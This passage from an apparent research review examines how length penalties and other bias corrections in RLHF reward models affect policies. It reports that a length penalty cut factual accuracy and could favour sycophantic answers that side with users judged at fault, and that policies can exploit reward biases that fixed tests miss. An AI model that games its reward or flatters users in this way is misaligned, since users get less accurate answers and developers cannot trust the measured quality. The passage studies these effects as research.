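| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty shortened answers by a sixth and lowered accuracy by 15 points. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy matched the starting model's, so the penalty caused the damage rather than RLHF in general. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, which suggests that the model retained the facts but answered open questions less carefully.

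The rise in confidence is small compared with the fall in accuracy, and the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. The choice of reward model may also have made the results worse. The researchers used Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that gave lower scores to wordy answers in mathematics, so they were adding a length penalty to a reward that the model's developers had already corrected. An older reward model or a lighter penalty might do less harm.

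A length penalty could also make models more likely to agree with the user. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault. After adjustment for the model and the prompt, responses that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favour them. In the training experiment, however, the models' tendency to give in to users showed no statistically significant change.

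There is less evidence on formatting. Its role probably depends on the reward model, because a policy can only gain from using headings and lists if the reward model scores them higher. *reward-lens* (2026) reports that a Skywork reward model penalised both formatting and a confident tone, while another model, ArmoRM, rewarded both. Those results rest on two pairs of responses for each feature, so they only weakly suggest that reward models differ.

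*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score from testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere or went too far. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and changes only the policy's starting point. Depending on that starting point, any of the three outcomes can occur, because the policy ends up writing responses that the test set doesn't represent.

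The paper also reviews 30 published corrections for length and other biases. With five of them, the policy got worse in at least one setting. With another 12, the policy was shown to improve, but too little was reported about its other features to rule out a new bias. The effect of the remaining 13 on a policy's true quality was not measured.

Some newer methods try to correct several biases together. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) presents a reward model that relies less on length and formatting without needing either bias to be specified. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses to look for specific habits that might be raising them. It found six in one model, and the researchers then retrained reward models on examples designed to counter such habits. The retrained models did better on tests of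 bias, but those tests use fixed responses, so they can't show what a policy would learn to exploit next.

To find out whether a length correction works, developers have to optimise against the corrected reward model and examine the answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends doing this from at least two different starting models, either with a short training run or by selecting the best of many answers. It also recommends reporting changes in confidence and sycophancy as well as length and correctness. Even with these checks, a policy may have picked up a habit that nobody measured.
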